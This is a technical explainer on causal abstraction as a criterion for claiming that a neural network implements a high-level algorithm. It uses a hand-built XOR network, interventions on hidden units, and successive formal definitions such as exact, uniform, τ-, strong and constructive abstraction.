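# Probabilistic Abstraction Criteria for Claims That a Neural Network Implements a High-Level Model

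## What it means to say that a network implements a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them, applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every one of these numbers, but that is seldom enough to understand the network. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description of what the arithmetic accomplishes, such as an algorithm, a causal diagram, or a form of Bayesian inference. When they think they have found one, they say that the network "implements" it.

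A claim that a network implements a model has two parts, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the "what" (the algorithm) and the "where" (the parts of the network that carry out its steps) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Someone who names only the algorithm has said little more than that the network gets the right answers.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early philosophical account of implementation, put forward by Hilary Putnam among others. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. Putnam himself and John Searle later showed that almost any object implements almost any computation if the mapping can be chosen freely enough. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations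 among the system's parts must also mirror those in the computation. Causal abstraction, a theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another, states this requirement mathematically, and interpretability researchers have taken many of their criteria from it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR for short, takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear formula can compute it. In *Deep Learning* (2016), the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the best linear fit outputs 0.5 on all four inputs, and then solves the problem by hand with one hidden layer of two units. Call the input bits a and b, and write ReLU(x) for whichever is larger, x or 0. The network is then:

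h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

z = h1 − 2·h2

The textbook version ends at z, and a threshold then sets the output y to 1 if z is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A probabilistic version replaces the threshold with P(y = 1) = σ(2(z − 0.5)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | z | y (threshold) | P(y = 1) |
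|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |

Now suppose someone wants to know which algorithm this network runs. Here are three candidates, each with its own intermediate steps.

| Candidate | What it works out on the way | Rule for the output |
|---|---|---|
| OR/AND | O = a OR b; N = a AND b | y = O AND NOT N |
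| Count | C = a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2 | y = 1 if C = 1, otherwise 0 |
| One-sided | L = a AND NOT b; R = b AND NOT a | y = L OR R |

All three models return the right answer on every input, but they store different information. The count model stores one number with three possible values, while the OR/AND model stores two bits. Only the one-sided model has a step that records which of the two inputs was on.

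### Why matching behaviour leaves the question open

The first table lists every input the network can receive, so no further test of its outputs can favour one candidate over another. Knowing how the network was trained does not settle the choice either. *Deep Learning* points out that training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what the hidden layers do, and that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, could reach other, equivalent solutions to XOR. In practice, it would usually find a messier solution than this one.

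Larger networks add another difficulty, because nobody can list all their inputs. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures, each showing three handwritten digits whose ink hue tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. Then the researchers edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between hue and shape. The networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, and hue-based labels disagree with shape-based labels just as often.

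More pictures of the same kind would not have exposed this. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower limit on error for any method that learns from observation alone, however much data it gets. In the worst case, the method's expected error on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement about interventions between any two models that fit the data perfectly. This is because the method receives the same data whichever of those two models is true, so it behaves the same way in both cases, and no single answer can be close to both.

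The digit networks and the XOR network illustrate different kinds of ignorance. Testing the digit networks on new inputs revealed a problem that earlier tests had missed. Every possible input to the XOR network has already been tried, so if there is a fact about which algorithm it runs, that fact is about its internals.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe the same problem in a blog post about a network that adds three numbers without error. The network might add the first two, store the sum, and then add the third, or it might do something else. To find out, they propose changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output. Two algorithms that give the same output on every undisturbed run can give different outputs when an intermediate step is forced to take a different value. The post cites earlier experiments in which networks with perfect task scores fell short on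 a test of this kind, where the experimenter swaps in internal values from a different input.

Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note that an experimenter can measure and set every small component of a network exactly, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. They therefore see no excuse for "just-so" stories about how a model works, and hold that claims about its structure should face strict attempts to falsify them.

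### Causal models and interventions

To say precisely what an experimenter changes and what should follow, researchers describe both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the standard definition. A causal model has endogenous variables, whose values the model works out, and exogenous variables, whose values come from outside. Each endogenous variable X has a structural equation, a rule that computes it from the others:

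X = F_X(other variables, u)

The context u is one complete setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, u determines the values of all the other variables, and M(u) denotes the resulting state of the model M.

A small example comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. A room has two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on or off, and daylight is present or absent, according to three fair coin tosses that make up the context. The room is lit if at least one of the three sources is on. Somebody who cannot reach the switch can still take out a bulb. Removing a bulb is an intervention: it overrides that bulb's equation with the constant "off" and leaves every other equation alone. In symbols, the intervention X ← x turns the model M into

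M_(X←x), which is M with X = x in place of X's own equation.

A model also comes with a list of allowed interventions, because some changes can't be made and others make no sense. For example, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) ask in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* what it could mean, under the ideal gas law, to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant.

The coin tosses put a probability distribution P over contexts. Since each context leads to exactly one state, this gives a distribution over states too: the probability of a state v is the total probability of the contexts that produce it. The same holds after an intervention i, which gives

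P^i(v) = P({u : M(u, i) = v})

where M(u, i) is the state that M reaches in context u after the intervention i. In the room, the chance of light is 7/8 if nobody touches anything, 3/4 with one bulb removed and 1/2 with both gone. An ordinary statistical model offers one distribution, whereas a causal model offers one for each intervention.

A feed-forward network, in which information flows only from input to output, meets this definition with nothing added. Its variables are the inputs, the activations and the output, its structural equations are the layer-by-layer arithmetic, and the context is whatever input somebody supplies. In the XOR network, a and b copy the two bits from outside, and h1, h2, z and y each have the equation already given. There is no loop and no chance anywhere, so the model is deterministic. (Some authors give the inputs a default value and treat supplying an input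 as one more intervention, a difference of bookkeeping.)

Intervening on a hidden unit can change the network's output. On the input (1, 0), the hidden units take the values h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so z is 1 and the output is 1. If we set h2 to 1 and let the rest of the network run as usual, z becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the output changes to 0. In the probabilistic version, P(y = 1) drops from 0.731 to 0.047. None of the four inputs produces the hidden state (1, 1) without intervention, and researchers disagree about whether a claim about the network should have to hold in such states.

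### Connecting the two levels

Call the network's own causal model the low-level model, L, and the proposed simpler model the high-level model, H. To compare them, one needs a dictionary. The state map, written τ, takes each complete state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model:

τ : states of L → states of H

The mapping from low-level states to high-level states usually discards detail. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, the low-level model tracks 99 individual voters and the high-level model tracks only the vote totals of three groups of 33, so a huge number of low-level states can map to the same high-level state.

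Once there is a state map, any distribution over low-level states yields one over high-level states, called the pushforward. Each high-level state collects the probability of all the low-level states that map to it:

τ(P_L)(v_H) = P_L({v_L : τ(v_L) = v_H})

where v_L and v_H stand for states of L and H. Suppose the four XOR inputs are equally likely, and take a crude state map that records only whether h2 is above zero. That happens on the input (1, 1) and on no other, so the pushforward gives "yes" a probability of 1/4 and "no" 3/4.

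Interventions need translating as well. The intervention map, ω, takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one:

ω : interventions on L → interventions on H

Some low-level interventions have no sensible high-level translation. In the voting example, the campaign can run one or both of two advertisements, and running an advertisement means the same thing at both levels. But forcing voter number 3 to vote yes does not correspond to any obvious intervention on the group totals, so Beckers and Halpern leave interventions on single voters off the list.

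With these pieces in place, the central requirement is short. Start with a low-level intervention. One can carry it out in the low-level model and translate the result with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the high-level model. The consistency condition requires both routes to end at the same place, for every allowed low-level intervention i:

τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i)

When nothing is random, each distribution puts all its probability on a single state. The condition then becomes the one Geiger, Harding and Icard write as τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), which means that running the altered network and translating the result gives the same state as running the altered algorithm.

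Cholesterol research provides an example of a failed abstraction. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials of diets that raised it found more disease and others found less. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute this contradiction to a bad state map. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on heart disease. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total, so both translate to the same high-level intervention, yet they lead to different rates of disease. A model that contains only total cholesterol makes a single prediction for that intervention, so it will be wrong about at least one of the diets.

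The formal definitions of abstraction differ mainly in how tightly they restrict τ and ω, which interventions they cover, and how much error they allow.

### Where probability comes in

The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* leaves out probability because it can seem out of place when a network is deterministic. But probability can enter at three points, and a claim that a network implements a probabilistic model is hard to assess without knowing which one is meant.

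The distribution of inputs can decide whether two models look alike, even though the network's equations stay fixed and only the context varies. If the input (1, 1) never occurs, XOR gives the same answers as OR. Beckers and Halpern object to the original version of the consistency condition partly because a well-chosen distribution can hide a clearly significant difference between models.

Probability can also appear in a network's output, since most modern networks produce numbers that define a probability for each possible answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, models the network as a causal model whose outputs are logits, the raw scores from which those probabilities are calculated. The computation itself is deterministic, so the probabilistic XOR network returns 0.731 every time it is given (1, 0). If someone then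 draws an answer at random, the context can include the draw as another outside variable, such as a number r distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with y = 1 whenever r is below 0.731. A criterion has to specify whether it compares probabilities, randomly drawn answers or thresholded answers. If it compares only thresholded answers, it treats a network that returns 0.731 and one that returns 0.999 as the same.

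Some high-level models are themselves stochastic. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, describes a common way to write them, which gives each variable a table of probabilities for its values given its causes. For example, a stochastic version of the count model could return 1 with probability 0.731 when C = 1 and with probability 0.269 otherwise.

A high-level model can also be random simply because it leaves out variables. For example, a high-level model of the thresholded XOR network might keep only a and y. If b is a fair coin, y is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so the model "y is a coin toss, whatever a is" satisfies the consistency condition for every intervention on a. This description is correct even though flipping a always flips the network's output if b is held fixed. If b is instead 1 nine times out of ten, the description fails, although the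 network hasn't changed.

### Two questions for every criterion

The last example shows that a model can pass a formal test and still explain very little, so it helps to ask two questions about each criterion.

The consistency condition covers a list of interventions, so in principle one mismatch is enough to refute a claim that a network implements a model, as with the two diets. This works only if researchers fix the state map, the intervention map and the list of interventions in advance. A researcher who can change the map after each failure, or remove the failed intervention from the list, may never have to give up the claim.

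More than one candidate model can fit the same network. When Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute XOR and tested two candidate algorithms against it, both fitted perfectly, each in several places. The list of candidates may also omit the true mechanism. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that uses interventions to eliminate candidates until the remaining ones agree with one another. It guarantees that these candidates also agree with the network, provided the original list included the right description. In some of their tests, every candidate relied on a unit that the network bypassed, and twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the guarantees that covered that unit.

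## Exact transformations: matching distributions under matched interventions

To turn the consistency condition into a definition, we have to choose which state maps and intervention maps to accept. Rubenstein and colleagues, who introduced the condition, call a high-level model H an exact transformation of a low-level model L if some state map τ and intervention map ω satisfy the condition, τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i), for every allowed low-level intervention i. They let τ be any function but require ω to be surjective and order-preserving.

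Surjective means that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise, the high-level model could make predictions about interventions that nobody can carry out in the network. To define order-preserving, we say that an intervention i comes before an intervention j if j sets every variable that i sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others. For example, removing one light bulb comes before removing both. Order-preserving means that if i comes before j at the low level, ω(i) must come before ω(j), so actions that can be combined in the network can also be combined in the algorithm.

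Rubenstein and colleagues show what can go wrong when ω does not preserve order. Let X1 be random, let X2 = −X1, and let X3 = X1 + X2 + noise. The state map keeps Y1 = X1 + X2 and Y2 = X3. In the high-level model, Y1 is random with the same distribution as X1, and Y2 = Y1 + noise. Without intervention, X1 and X2 cancel, so Y1 is always 0 in the low-level model but random in the high-level one. Every distribution still matches if ω translates "do nothing" as "set Y1 to 0", and "set X2 to 0" as "do nothing". But an undisturbed low-level system then corresponds to a high-level system under intervention, and vice versa. An order-preserving ω rules this out, because doing nothing comes before every other intervention in the order.

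The same τ must work for every intervention. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) contrasts this with weaker notions of consistency, under which the map between the levels may change from one intervention to the next. The definition is still used, sometimes in altered form. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), for example, lets τ and ω be undefined in places and requires τ, not just ω, to be surjective.

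The definition does not require H to be simpler than L. Every model is an exact transformation of itself, and Geiger and colleagues point out that any reversible recoding of its variables is also an exact transformation of it, provided the interventions are recoded to match. In the XOR network, for example, replacing h1 and h2 with their sum and difference would lose no information.

### The voting example

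Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with the election from the previous section. The low-level model has variables for the 99 votes, the two advertisements and the total number of votes in favour. Outside factors determine which advertisements the campaign runs and how each voter responds to them. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the individual votes with three group totals, G1, G2 and G3, and replaces the overall total with a variable for who won. Adding up the votes by group reduces 2^99 possible voting patterns to 34^3 = 39,304 combinations of totals. Interventions are allowed only on the advertisements, and ω leaves these interventions unchanged.

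To check the condition, consider the intervention "run the first advertisement". In the low-level model, 99 people vote, and adding up their votes by group gives a distribution over the three totals. In the high-level model, the same intervention gives a distribution over the totals directly. The two distributions match if the outside factors in the high-level model have the right distribution, which we can always find by adding up the voters' possible responses by group.

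Beckers and Halpern also assume that members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. This assumption makes the groups meaningful (such as older wealthy voters or young singles), but the calculation doesn't use it. If we sorted the 99 voters into three groups at random, the resulting model would also be an exact transformation.

As noted earlier, forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious translation, and if any pattern of votes is possible, no choice of ω will work. Any real intervention on the high-level model fixes at least one of its variables, but forcing voter 3 fixes none of them, since G1 can still be anything from 1 to 33. The only other translation is "do nothing", which fails because G1 is sometimes 0 when there is no intervention. So either the list of interventions must exclude single voters or the high-level model is wrong. Forcing all 33 members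 of a group at once avoids this problem because it fixes the group's total.

### What the definition was for

One of the three uses Rubenstein and colleagues had in mind is dropping variables. You can drop a variable if it affects nothing else in the model, or if the model has no loops and nobody intervenes on that variable. In the XOR network, anyone who intervenes only on the inputs can therefore drop h1, h2 and z, and keep a, b and y. If a dropped variable influenced two of the remaining ones, their noise terms become correlated, so the definition has to allow correlated noise.

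Another use is to average. Suppose n variables W_j affect m variables Z_i through a table of coefficients A, so that Z_i is the sum of A_ij·W_j over all j, plus noise. If every column of A adds up to the same number a, meaning that each W_j has the same total effect on the Zs, then

mean(Z) = (an/m) · mean(W) + noise

and the model with just the two averages is an exact transformation. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m; Beckers and Halpern's restatement has the missing n.) With a single outcome, the condition is that every W_j has the same effect on it. The two kinds of cholesterol don't meet it.

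The last use is to pass from a process over time to the state it settles into. For example, if x_(t+1) = 0.5·x_t + e, with the same e at every step, then x settles at 2e whatever its starting value. Here τ maps the whole history to its limit, and an intervention holds a variable at one value for all time. When several variables influence one another from step to step, the equilibrium model can contain a loop even though the step-by-step model has none. Causal models with loops can therefore be interpreted as descriptions of such equilibria.

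All of these depend on allowing only a few interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their transformations would no longer be exact if the low-level model allowed more interventions. For instance, setting a single W_j fails for the same reason as forcing a single voter.

### Two unrelated models that pass

Beckers and Halpern mainly object that models that have nothing to do with each other can satisfy the definition. Take any two deterministic models, M1 and M2. Choose one context for each, u1 and u2, and let v1 and v2 be the states they lead to. Give each context probability 1 in its own model, and allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing. Let one state map send every state of M1 to v2, and another send every state of M2 to v1.

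M2 is then an exact transformation of M1. We only need to check the empty intervention, under which M1 is in state v1 with probability 1, τ maps v1 to v2, and M2 is in state v2 with probability 1. The same argument works in the other direction, so if M1 is the XOR network on the input (1, 0) and M2 is the room with one bulb on and no daylight, each is an exact transformation of the other.

Whether a high-level model passes depends on the distribution, because the definition constrains the model only in states that have positive probability under some allowed intervention. In every other state, its equations can be anything. For example, the model y = a OR b counts as an exact transformation of the XOR network if τ keeps a, b and y, nobody intervenes, and the input (1, 1) never occurs.

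A freely chosen ω can also hide differences between models, even when the distribution does not. Beckers and Halpern compare two models that each have two binary variables. In the first, X2 copies X1. In the second, X1 and X2 have separate outside causes and no connection. The allowed interventions on the first model set X1 to 0 or 1. The allowed interventions on the second set both variables at once, to (0, 0) or (1, 1). Let τ be the identity, and let ω translate "set X1 to 0" as "set both to 0", and likewise for 1. Every allowed intervention now leads to the same state in both models, whatever the distribution, even though X1 causes X2 only in the first. They match because the translated intervention sets X2 directly, whereas the first model computes it from X1. If τ leaves states unchanged, one would expect ω to leave interventions unchanged too, and then the models no longer match.

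### Requiring a fit for every distribution

Beckers and Halpern propose a stricter criterion to prevent convenient distributions from hiding differences between the models. For fixed τ and ω, H is a uniform transformation of L if, for every distribution P_L over low-level contexts, there is a distribution P_H over high-level contexts that makes H an exact transformation of L.

They prove that this is equivalent to a condition with no probabilities in it. There must be a function τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that

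τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. The reason is that "every distribution" includes the ones that put all their weight on a single context, so the models have to agree one context at a time. For a network, a context is an input. A single input on which the condition fails is therefore enough to refute the claim, however rare that input may be.

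This rules out the OR model. If the input (1, 1) has probability 1, the network's state maps to a = 1, b = 1, y = 0, which no context of the OR model produces without an intervention. The voting model passes because its distribution of totals could always be adjusted to fit.

Uniformity does not rule out Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models under the state map they specify, although they write that it does. That map sends every state of M1 to v2, so for any distribution chosen for M1, the pushforward puts probability 1 on v2, and M2 can match it by putting all its weight on u2. In terms of the equivalent condition, τ_U sends every context to u2.

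Uniformity has an effect once τ distinguishes between states. Suppose τ maps XOR network states with y = 1 to "one bulb on, room lit" and states with y = 0 to "one bulb on, room dark". If the input is (1, 0) with probability 1, the transformation is still exact. But if the input is (0, 0) with probability 1, the network maps to a dark room with one bulb on, which the room's equations never produce, so uniformity fails. Excluding the constant map takes a separate requirement, that τ be surjective, meaning that every high-level state represents some low-level state. Beckers and Halpern add this requirement in their next definition, τ-abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues do without it, as Zennaro notes, but *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) includes it in its general account of abstraction.

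Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, require consistency over a chosen set of distributions, rather than over just one or all of them. They consider uniform transformations infeasible to learn from data, because that would take data from infinitely many environments. This is a serious problem in climate research but matters less for neural networks, because researchers can supply any input they like, though they still can't try every input to a large network.

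### A reply from causal spaces

Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024) argue in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* that the complaint about distributions is really about structural equations. In an ordinary causal model, the distribution over contexts generates both the undisturbed behaviour and the behaviour under every intervention, so choosing a convenient distribution affects all of these at once. A causal space consists of a distribution P over states and, for each set S of variables, a kernel K_S that gives the distribution resulting from setting S to any chosen values. It has no equations or contexts. Setting no variables must give back P, and variables that have been set must keep their values. Otherwise, P and the kernels are independent of each other.

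Buchholz and colleagues split consistency into two conditions. First, the state map, which may be stochastic, must carry the low-level P to the high-level P. Second, for every low-level state v and every set S of high-level variables, setting the low-level variables that correspond to S to their values in v and then applying the map must give the same distribution as applying the map to v and then setting S to the resulting values. Because the second condition applies to each state separately, improbable states count as much as common ones. An assignment of low-level variables to high-level variables determines which interventions correspond, so ω can't be chosen freely and there is no list of allowed interventions to shorten. They conclude that choosing the probabilities cannot hide a difference between two causal spaces.

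That is fair if the kernels are given, but a neural network is specified by equations, and deriving kernels from them requires a distribution over inputs. The result therefore still depends on the choice of probabilities, as the earlier model "y is a coin toss, whatever a is" shows. Suppose a corresponds to the high-level a, and all the network's other variables, including b, correspond to the high-level y. As before, the model passes if b is a fair coin, now for every state and every set of variables, and fails if b is usually 1.

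The constant map also passes. It sends every state to v2, so the second condition tests the high-level kernels only at v2, where setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that their condition leaves the high-level kernels unconstrained at states with probability zero. They prove that the low-level space and the map allow at most one high-level space only when the map is surjective.

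### The XOR network with nothing but the empty intervention

Suppose the four XOR inputs are equally likely and τ keeps a, b and y. If only the empty intervention is allowed, there is one equation to check, and a high-level model passes exactly when it gives probability 1/4 to each of the four rows of the XOR table. Requiring the same τ to work for every intervention adds no constraint here, because there is only one intervention.

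Three quite different models meet this test. In the forward model, a and b are coin tosses and y = a XOR b. In the backward model, a and y are coin tosses and b = a XOR y, so the output is a cause of the input. In the dice model, one roll of a four-sided die picks a row of the table, and a, b and y each copy their entry from it without influencing one another. Uniformity is no help, since both wrong models can reproduce any distribution over the four rows. Only more interventions can separate them:

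| High-level model | Empty intervention only | Also setting a | Also setting a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: y = a XOR b | passes | passes | passes |
| Backward: b = a XOR y | passes | passes | fails |
| Dice: one roll fixes all three | passes | fails | fails |

The backward model matches the network under interventions on a because, when a is set to 1, b and y are fair coin flips with opposite values in both models. When b is set to 1 instead, the network always returns the opposite of a, but in the backward model y is independent of a. No other choice of ω would remove this mismatch.

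The same thing happens with less artificial models, and the errors can be large. In *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), Xia and Bareinboim describe a two-stage drug whose high-level model records only whether a patient took both stages and whether the patient recovered. They construct two high-level models that reproduce the observed distribution exactly, so both are exact transformations of the true model when only the empty intervention is allowed. One predicts that 95% of patients would recover if everyone took both stages, and the other predicts 29%. The true figure is 50%.

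Even the full set of input interventions doesn't settle the original question about the XOR network. The OR/AND, count and one-sided models all pass, because τ can compute their intermediate steps from a and b without using the hidden units. To test where a step takes place, we have to define τ so that it reads the step from the hidden layer, and then intervene there. For example, if τ reads the count model's C from h1, then setting h1 to 1 and leaving h2 alone gives y = 1 on three inputs but y = 0 on (1, 1), whereas the count model returns 1 whenever C is 1. This refutes the claim that h1 stores the count. But if the list of allowed interventions includes only joint settings of the two units, to (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), the same claim passes, because the network returns 0, 1 and 0, just as the count model does for C = 0, 1 and 2.

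## Abstractions in which the state map fixes the interventions

The test of whether h1 stores the count gave different results depending on which hidden-unit settings the researcher listed. Beckers and Halpern want to take such decisions away from the researcher. In their proposal, the map from network states to high-level states determines how network interventions correspond to high-level ones. In the stricter versions, it also determines which interventions to test.

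### Working out ω from τ

An intervention X ← x fixes some variables and leaves the rest open. Let Rst(x) be the set of all states in which X has the value x and the other variables have any values at all, including combinations that the model's equations never produce. To translate the intervention, apply τ to every state in this set. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some variables Y have the values y, then X ← x translates as Y ← y:

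ω_τ(X ← x) = Y ← y   if   τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

At most one high-level intervention can meet this condition. If none does, X ← x has no translation.

In the thresholded XOR network, z can be folded into the output rule, so that y = 1 if h1 − 2·h2 is at least 0.5. Suppose τ keeps a, b and y, and computes the OR/AND model's two steps from the hidden units, with O = 1 if h1 is at least 1 and N = 1 if h2 is at least 1. Setting h1 to 2 allows every state with h1 = 2, and τ maps these states onto the high-level states with O = 1, so the intervention translates to O ← 1. Setting h1 to 1 has the same translation, but forcing a single voter in the election still has none.

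Deriving ω from τ also rules out the match between the two small models, which held only because ω translated "set X1" as "set both variables". When τ is the identity, ω must now be the identity too.

### τ-abstraction

A τ-abstraction must satisfy the context-by-context equation for uniform transformations, with ω_τ in place of a freely chosen ω. Beckers and Halpern also require τ and the function between contexts, τ_U, to be surjective, and the allowed high-level interventions to be exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. The definition does not require specifying a probability distribution.

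Surjectivity rules out high-level models with invented parts. Any model can be enlarged by adding a switch that influences every other variable. These variables follow their original equations when the switch is on and arbitrary equations when it is off. If τ maps each state of the original model to the same state with the switch on, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though its behavior with the switch off is made up. It is not a τ-abstraction, because no low-level state maps to a state with the switch off.

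Requiring τ to be surjective also rules out the state maps that the XOR example allowed. All three candidate models passed every input intervention because τ could compute their intermediate steps from a and b. Such a map never produces the high-level state a = 0, b = 0, O = 1, so it isn't surjective. If the model includes a and b as well as O, τ has to read O from another part of the network.

The list of interventions is still a free choice. If it contains only the empty intervention, the backward model (in which the output causes the input b) and the dice model are both τ-abstractions of the network.

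### Strong abstraction

A strong τ-abstraction removes that choice. Every intervention on the high-level model must be the translation of some low-level intervention, and the test covers every low-level intervention that has a translation. The test therefore includes setting b to 1, and the backward model predicts the result incorrectly.

In an example from Beckers and Halpern, a reasonable high-level model has interventions with no low-level counterpart. The low-level model is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels. The high-level model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two numbers never differ by more than 2,500, and we can't always set one while leaving the other completely open. The model is a τ-abstraction but not a strong one. A model whose only variable counts the black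 pixels in the two halves combined is a strong τ-abstraction.

In another example, a low-level intervention prevents the high-level model from being a τ-abstraction. The low-level variables are an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If we set only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible because velocity and height can vary. Setting the mass therefore maps to the empty high-level intervention, even though changing the mass changes the energies. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if the only allowed low-level interventions are the empty one and those that set all three variables.

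A strong abstraction has to account for every low-level variable that affects the ones it keeps. Suppose τ keeps a, b and y and ignores the hidden units. Setting h2 to 1 then corresponds to no intervention in the high-level model, but it changes the network's output on the input (1, 0). So although y = a XOR b correctly describes what the network computes, it isn't a strong abstraction of the network unless we first remove h1 and h2 from the low-level model.

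### Constructive abstraction

In a constructive abstraction, the state map also splits into separate pieces. The low-level variables fall into groups, one for each high-level variable and possibly one for leftovers, and

τ(v) = (τ_1(z_1), …, τ_n(z_n))

where z_i is the state of group i. This rules out high-level variables that share low-level parts, like the two pixel counts.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* defines such a map by how it groups the variables and how it groups the values each group can take. In one example, a study of restaurant meals and body mass index, the map drops the restaurant, keeps the dish and the body mass index, and replaces the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein (C, F and P) with calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Grouping the variables must not create causal loops. If a unit in layer 1 affects a unit in layer 2, which affects a unit in layer 3, the units in layers 1 and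 3 cannot form a group that excludes the unit in layer 2.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. One of their examples suggests why this might be true, because the abstraction fails to be strong when two high-level variables depend on the same low-level variable. Let Y1 = X1 OR X3 and Y2 = X2 OR X3. Setting X3 to 0 leaves all four combinations of Y1 and Y2 possible, so it translates to no intervention on the high-level model. But it changes Y1 and Y2 whenever X3 would have been 1 and X1 and X2 would have been 0.

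### Testing the three candidates on the XOR network

To test the OR/AND model, we set both hidden units by hand and compare the network's output with the model's prediction, O AND NOT N.

| h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Network's y | O | N | Model's y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
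| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model is right in the first six rows, three of which are combinations that no input produces. The hidden units also compute O and N correctly from the inputs. So if h1 can only be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can only be 0 or 1, the OR/AND model is a constructive abstraction of the thresholded network.

The last row refutes it. No network input makes h1 equal to 5, but an experimenter can set h1 to 5, and a ReLU unit can output any non-negative number if its own input is large enough. No other rules for reading O from h1 alone and N from h2 alone would work either. The network returns 1 at (h1, h2) = (1, 0) and at (5, 1), so N must be 0 both when h2 = 0 and when h2 = 1, and O must be 1 when h1 = 1. The model would then predict 1 at (1, 1), where the network returns 0.

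Testing for strong abstraction still requires choosing which values a unit can take, although the criterion was meant to leave no choice about what to test. For the OR/AND model, that choice determines whether the criterion is met. Lorenz and Tull define a weaker criterion, interchange abstraction, which allows only values that some input produces in the unit concerned. The OR/AND model meets this weaker criterion.

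The count model does better if C can depend on both hidden units. Let C = 1 whenever h1 − 2·h2 is at least 0.5. Otherwise, let C = 2 if h2 is above 0 and C = 0 if it is not. This gives the right count on all four inputs, and the network returns 1 exactly when C = 1, whatever values we write into the hidden units, including 5 and 1. The count model is therefore a constructive abstraction, with the whole hidden layer as one group. It passes easily because the state map itself does the last step of the network's arithmetic. Still, two different algorithms pass the same strict test on the first six settings.

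The one-sided model fails however we read the hidden layer, and we can show this without any interventions. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so any function of the hidden layer gives the same L and the same R for both. But the model requires L = 1 and R = 0 on one input and the reverse on the other.

### Concepts spread over several units

In larger networks, a concept often corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted sum of many units, rather than to units of its own. The distributed version of constructive abstraction allows for this by first rewriting the activations in new coordinates, using an invertible function ρ called an alignment map, and then looking for a constructive abstraction in those coordinates.

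Lorenz and Tull formalize this by combining all the network's equations into one function F, which takes a complete state and recomputes every variable from it. In the new coordinates given by ρ, this function becomes ρ∘F∘ρ⁻¹. They require that ρ∘F∘ρ⁻¹ describe a model without loops and that ρ not mix inputs with other variables. To intervene on a new coordinate, we convert the activations with ρ, overwrite that coordinate and convert back with ρ⁻¹.

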